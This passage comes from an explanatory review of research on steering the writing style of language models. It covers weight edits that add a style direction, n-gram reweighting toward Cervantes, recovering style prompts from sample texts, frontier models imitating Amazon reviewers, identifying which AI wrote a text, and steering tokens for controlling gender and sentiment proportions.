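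The difference probably arises because a request can contain the word "hooray", which the model only has to copy. A direction for enthusiasm raises the probability of many cheerful words at once without singling out the required one.

RePS was slightly ahead at the broadest level, but it harmed the answers more. Its combined score was 2.89, compared with 3.14 for requests with examples. This score is the harmonic mean of the ratings for the goal, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. As with guidance, increasing the strength helped only up to a point. Beyond that, the answers expressed the goal more strongly but became less fluent and followed the instruction less well.

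A language model scored the answers, so it is unclear whether an average of 2.66 means that the models often left out the requested phrase or that they used it awkwardly. A word search could have shown whether an answer contained a phrase such as "hooray". Llama 3.1 had particular trouble with phrases such as "(i.e.,", scoring 1.89 with a plain request and 2.86 with three examples. Adding more examples, up to 16, usually raised scores only slightly at the finest level and sometimes lowered them.

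### Editing a style into the weights

A request takes up space in the prompt, and a developer who wants the same style in every answer has to send it every time. Xu and Sheng build the style into the model's weights instead. They ran 10,000 instructions through a model twice, once with a system prompt describing the style and once without, and recorded the internal values h at the last token of each prompt. The style direction is the average difference, scaled to length 1:

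r = average of (h with style − h without style)

r̂ = r / |r|

They then changed every weight matrix W that writes to the network's main information channel:

W′ = W + α r̂ r̂ᵀ W

If a layer would have written the vector o to this channel, the edited layer writes o + α(r̂ · o)r̂. The component of o along the style direction r̂ grows by a factor of 1 + α, and the rest stays the same. The best values of α were between 1.1 and 1.4, so the edit more than doubled the style component.

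Because r̂ appears twice in the formula, replacing it with its opposite changes nothing, so "happy" and an exactly opposite style would produce the same edit. As printed, the formula strengthens whatever tendency a layer already has along the line r̂ defines, so it can produce a style only where the layers already tend towards it.

The table shows averages for Llama 3 (8 billion parameters, 2024) over eight styles, including happy, concise, poetic and French. GPT-4o scored the answers. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

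| Method | Quality, out of 10 | In the requested style |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.89 | 0% |
| System prompt | 7.62 | 99% |
| DPO | 7.71 | 82% |
| Edit with α = 1.0 | 5.23 | 45% |
| Edit with the best α for each style | 7.13 | 95% |
| Edit, then DPO | 7.95 | 96% |

In Xu and Sheng's table, the system prompt does better than the edit on both measures, although they write that the edit achieves substantially higher style adherence. The edit has a clearer advantage when it combines styles. Adding the directions for "pessimistic" and "poetic" gave the right mixture in 95% of answers, and adding those for "emoji" and "poetic" did so in 92%. A system prompt asking for a mixed style did so in 75%.

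The low quality at α = 1.0 is odd, since a weaker edit should do less damage. One possible reason is that GPT-4o's instructions for scoring quality include style adherence as well as helpfulness and accuracy. An answer that misses the style therefore loses quality points, which makes the column a poor measure of fluency.

The edit also made the models less truthful. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Llama 3's score fell from 59.1 to 55.6 and that of Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters, 2024) fell from 60.2 to 56.8. Their scores on six other tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. Xu and Sheng suggest that the edit makes a model slightly more likely to state unverified claims confidently.

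Like the directions in SteerEval, this edit works best for broad styles. When it was used to create "a botanist specializing in subtropical orchids", the model answered inconsistently and lacked the expertise it showed when a prompt described the character. The edit can only activate patterns the model already has, while a prompt can also supply new details.

### Adding an author's word sequences

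A style such as Cervantes's is hard to describe in a request, but it is easy to count which words follow which in *Don Quixote*. The rule that Ahmed tested on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters from around the start of 2024, uses such counts:

new score = old score + λ × Σₙ wₙ × log Pₙ(word | preceding words)

P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the word's probabilities according to counts of single tokens, pairs and triples in the book, with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The rule can only lower scores. If a word follows the previous two half the time in the book, the triple counts alone multiply its weight by 0.5^0.6 ≈ 0.66 at λ = 1. A word that never occurs in the book keeps its full weight.

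Ahmed prints the texts the model generated after "I still remember the moment when everything began to change". The table gives each text's perplexity under TinyLlama, as a measure of fluency, and under the book's counts, as a measure of style. Lower perplexity is supposed to be better in both columns.

| Setting | Generated text | Fluency | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | A friend comforts the narrator | 1.9 | 784 |
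| λ = 0.2 | The narrator finds a rose | 2.1 | 646 |
| λ = 0.4 | The same phrases about rain, salt and sun, again and again | 1.4 | 393 |
| λ = 0.6 | A kitchen scene that gets stuck on "You're welcome" | 1.7 | 2,632 |
| λ = 1.0 | A dinner scene in which a mother collapses | 2.9 | 6,827 |
| Request for Cervantes's style | The narrator meets a knight with a sword | 2.1 | 172 |

Of the five values of λ, 0.4 has the best score in both columns, but the text generated at that value repeats itself in a loop. The request that mentioned Cervantes produced a readable story, but the narrator sits on a grandparents' porch and tells it in plain modern English. Mentioning Cervantes seems to have changed the subject more than the wording.

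Over all 20 prompts, λ = 0.1 appeared to improve both measures, lowering the fluency measure from 43.4 to 21.1 and the style measure from 4,751 to 3,578. Asking the model for the style lowered the fluency measure to 7.6 and cut the style measure by 77%. At λ = 0.9 and above, the fluency measure exceeded 2,400. No value of λ improved the style measure for news headlines and scientific abstracts, which have many authors.

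The gain at λ = 0.1 may come from very few texts. The uncontrolled text in the table has a perplexity of 1.9, far below the average of 43.4. If 19 of the 20 texts had a perplexity of about 2, the other would need a perplexity of about 830 to produce that average. A change in that one text could then halve the average.

Ahmed found that further training on headlines worked best, improving the style measure by 93% and the fluency measure by 97%. But a 97% reduction from 43.4 leaves a perplexity of about 1.4, the same as the loop at λ = 0.4. The scores therefore don't rule out that the headline model repeated itself.

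### Turning a sample text into a request

In *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, Kim and Jurgens (2026) turn a sample of someone's writing into a written style request, rather than counting words. The user can read the request, edit it and give it to any chatbot.

They start from a style model S, which converts a text into a list of numbers. It has learned to give similar numbers to texts by the same author and different numbers to texts by different authors. The aim is a request that makes a chatbot write a new text y whose style is as close as possible to that of the sample x:

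minimise |S(x) − S(y)|

Kim and Jurgens built training data in which they already knew the request, because there are far too many possible requests to search for the best one directly. GPT-4o suggested style features such as "use antithesis for effect", which the researchers narrowed down to 1,010. Three open models with 13 to 14 billion parameters, all from late 2024, then wrote 1.8 million answers to questions from internet forums, following one to ten of the features at a time. A small added network learned to convert each answer's style numbers into 20 artificial tokens, and Ministral (8 billion parameters, 2024) had to reproduce the original request from those tokens.

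One resulting list included formal vocabulary, interjections for surprise, a high density of nouns and "a flowchart-like logic". On answers outside its training data, the system recovered the true request much better than Ministral did when prompted to describe the text's style directly. Ministral's descriptions matched the true request less closely than a request picked at random from the dataset did.

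The random requests had an advantage because they were phrased like the true ones. But Ministral's descriptions still did worse than the random requests when its instructions specified the same length and sentence structure, and also on measures that compare meaning rather than wording. So a chatbot's description of someone's style is a doubtful basis for imitating it, at least with a model of this size.

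The recovered requests could also control the style of new text. Kim and Jurgens used them to generate answers to new questions and compared the results with several baselines, including prompts that showed Ministral the sample and asked it to imitate the style. The new texts came 13% closer in style to samples written by language models and 26% closer to samples written by people. They measured the distance with the same style model that supplied the input, which favours their system, but two other style models gave the same ranking.

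These are relative distances, so they don't show whether a reader would recognise the author. The system also learned only from combinations of the 1,010 features. A habit outside that list, such as a favourite phrase or a recurring spelling mistake, would be hard for it to reproduce.

### Frontier models imitating a person

Models with 8 billion parameters are small by current standards. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, gave six much stronger models three Amazon reviews by one person and asked for a review of another kind of product in the same style. They did this for 100 reviewers whose style was especially consistent. The models date from November and December 2025 and are no longer at the frontier. Most of the developers don't publish the models' sizes.

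Each model wrote 200 reviews from a simple request with minimal instructions and 200 from a detailed one that added guidance on style and a strong warning against copying. A model trained to recognise authors then measured how far each review was from the three samples. A review passed if its distance was below the value that best separated same-author from different-author pairs of human reviews.

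| Model | Reviews that passed | Copied sentences, simple request | Copied sentences, detailed request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% | 38 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0% | 13 | 1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 34 | 47 |

Gemini's lead came largely from reusing the samples. When Gupta and Ishihara compared the reviewers' own texts in the same way, they found 58 identical sentences. Gemini also reused sentences with the product name changed, turning a complaint about "the Proctor-Silex" into one about "the off-brand torture device". It copied almost as much when the prompt forbade copying.

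The average distance between two human reviews was 0.20 if the same person wrote both and 0.37 if different people did. Gemini's reviews were 0.30 from their samples and Claude's were 0.38. The other four models averaged more than 0.43, so their imitations were further from the target than another person's review would typically be. The detailed request hardly helped, and it made Grok's imitations worse, raising the distance from 0.45 to 0.53.

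One explanation is that these models have strong styles of their own that a request has to overcome. The latest models do have such styles. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models released between September 2024 and October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, named the right company for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, without a list of candidates. It could do this even for two models released after it.

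Its explanations, and those of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, point to fairly stable habits. GPT models hedge their claims and often use aphorisms, Claude models put spaces around their dashes, and Gemini models give invented people the same common names. The texts came from ordinary writing tasks that didn't ask the models to sound like a particular person, so Desai and colleagues' results don't show how much of a company's style would survive such a request. The results also don't show whether the newest models would imitate the Amazon reviewers any better.

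### Asking for a proportion over many outputs

A style request normally applies to one text, but a publisher might want the nurse to be a man in half of its stories about nurses. As the chatbot section described, models are bad at matching stated rates across their answers. In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) tested this for gender, race and sentiment in texts about 39 occupations. The targets were either equal shares or, for gender, the real shares in the British and American workforce.

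They sent about 100 separate prompts per occupation and measured the error as the average gap between the target share and the produced share. If the target is half women and a model always chooses men, the error is 0.5. All four models date from 2024, and the figures are averages over the six tests.

| Model | No instruction | Proportion stated in the prompt | Ordinary fine-tuning | Trained codes |
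|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.238 | 0.247 | 0.102 | 0.082 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.267 | 0.311 | 0.135 | 0.085 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.280 | 0.319 | 0.142 | 0.103 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.222 | 0.250 | 0.131 | 0.116 |

Stating the proportion made the average slightly worse for every model. In the sentiment test, for example, the target was three equally common sentiments, and a model that always chose the same one for a given occupation would have the largest possible error, 0.444. With the proportions in the prompt, three of the four models had errors between 0.435 and 0.444, so they almost never varied their answers for a given occupation, although they were instructed to.

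The last column uses control codes again. Jiang and colleagues added a "steering token" for each value, such as one for male and one for female. Training adjusts the probabilities P of these tokens towards the target shares P* by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Σᵢ P*(i) × log(P*(i) / P(i))

which is zero only when the two sets of shares are the same. A second part of the training rewards answers that match their token and penalises those that don't. To generate a text, the program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, and the model continues from there. It made little difference whether the tokens were "0" and "1", "man" and "woman" or "he" and "she", because training gave them their meaning.

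This worked well for short answers, where the share of male answers closely followed the probability of the male token. It worked less well for stories about a day in someone's working life. The codes reduced the average error for sentiment from 0.35 to 0.22, but the error for gender stayed at about 0.3. Jiang and colleagues suggest that in longer texts the model's existing associations between jobs and gender are harder to override.

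A developer who controls the prompt could set the proportion in code instead of asking the model for it. A program can pick "man" or "woman" at random before each call and put that word in the request, so the model only has to follow one ordinary request at a time.
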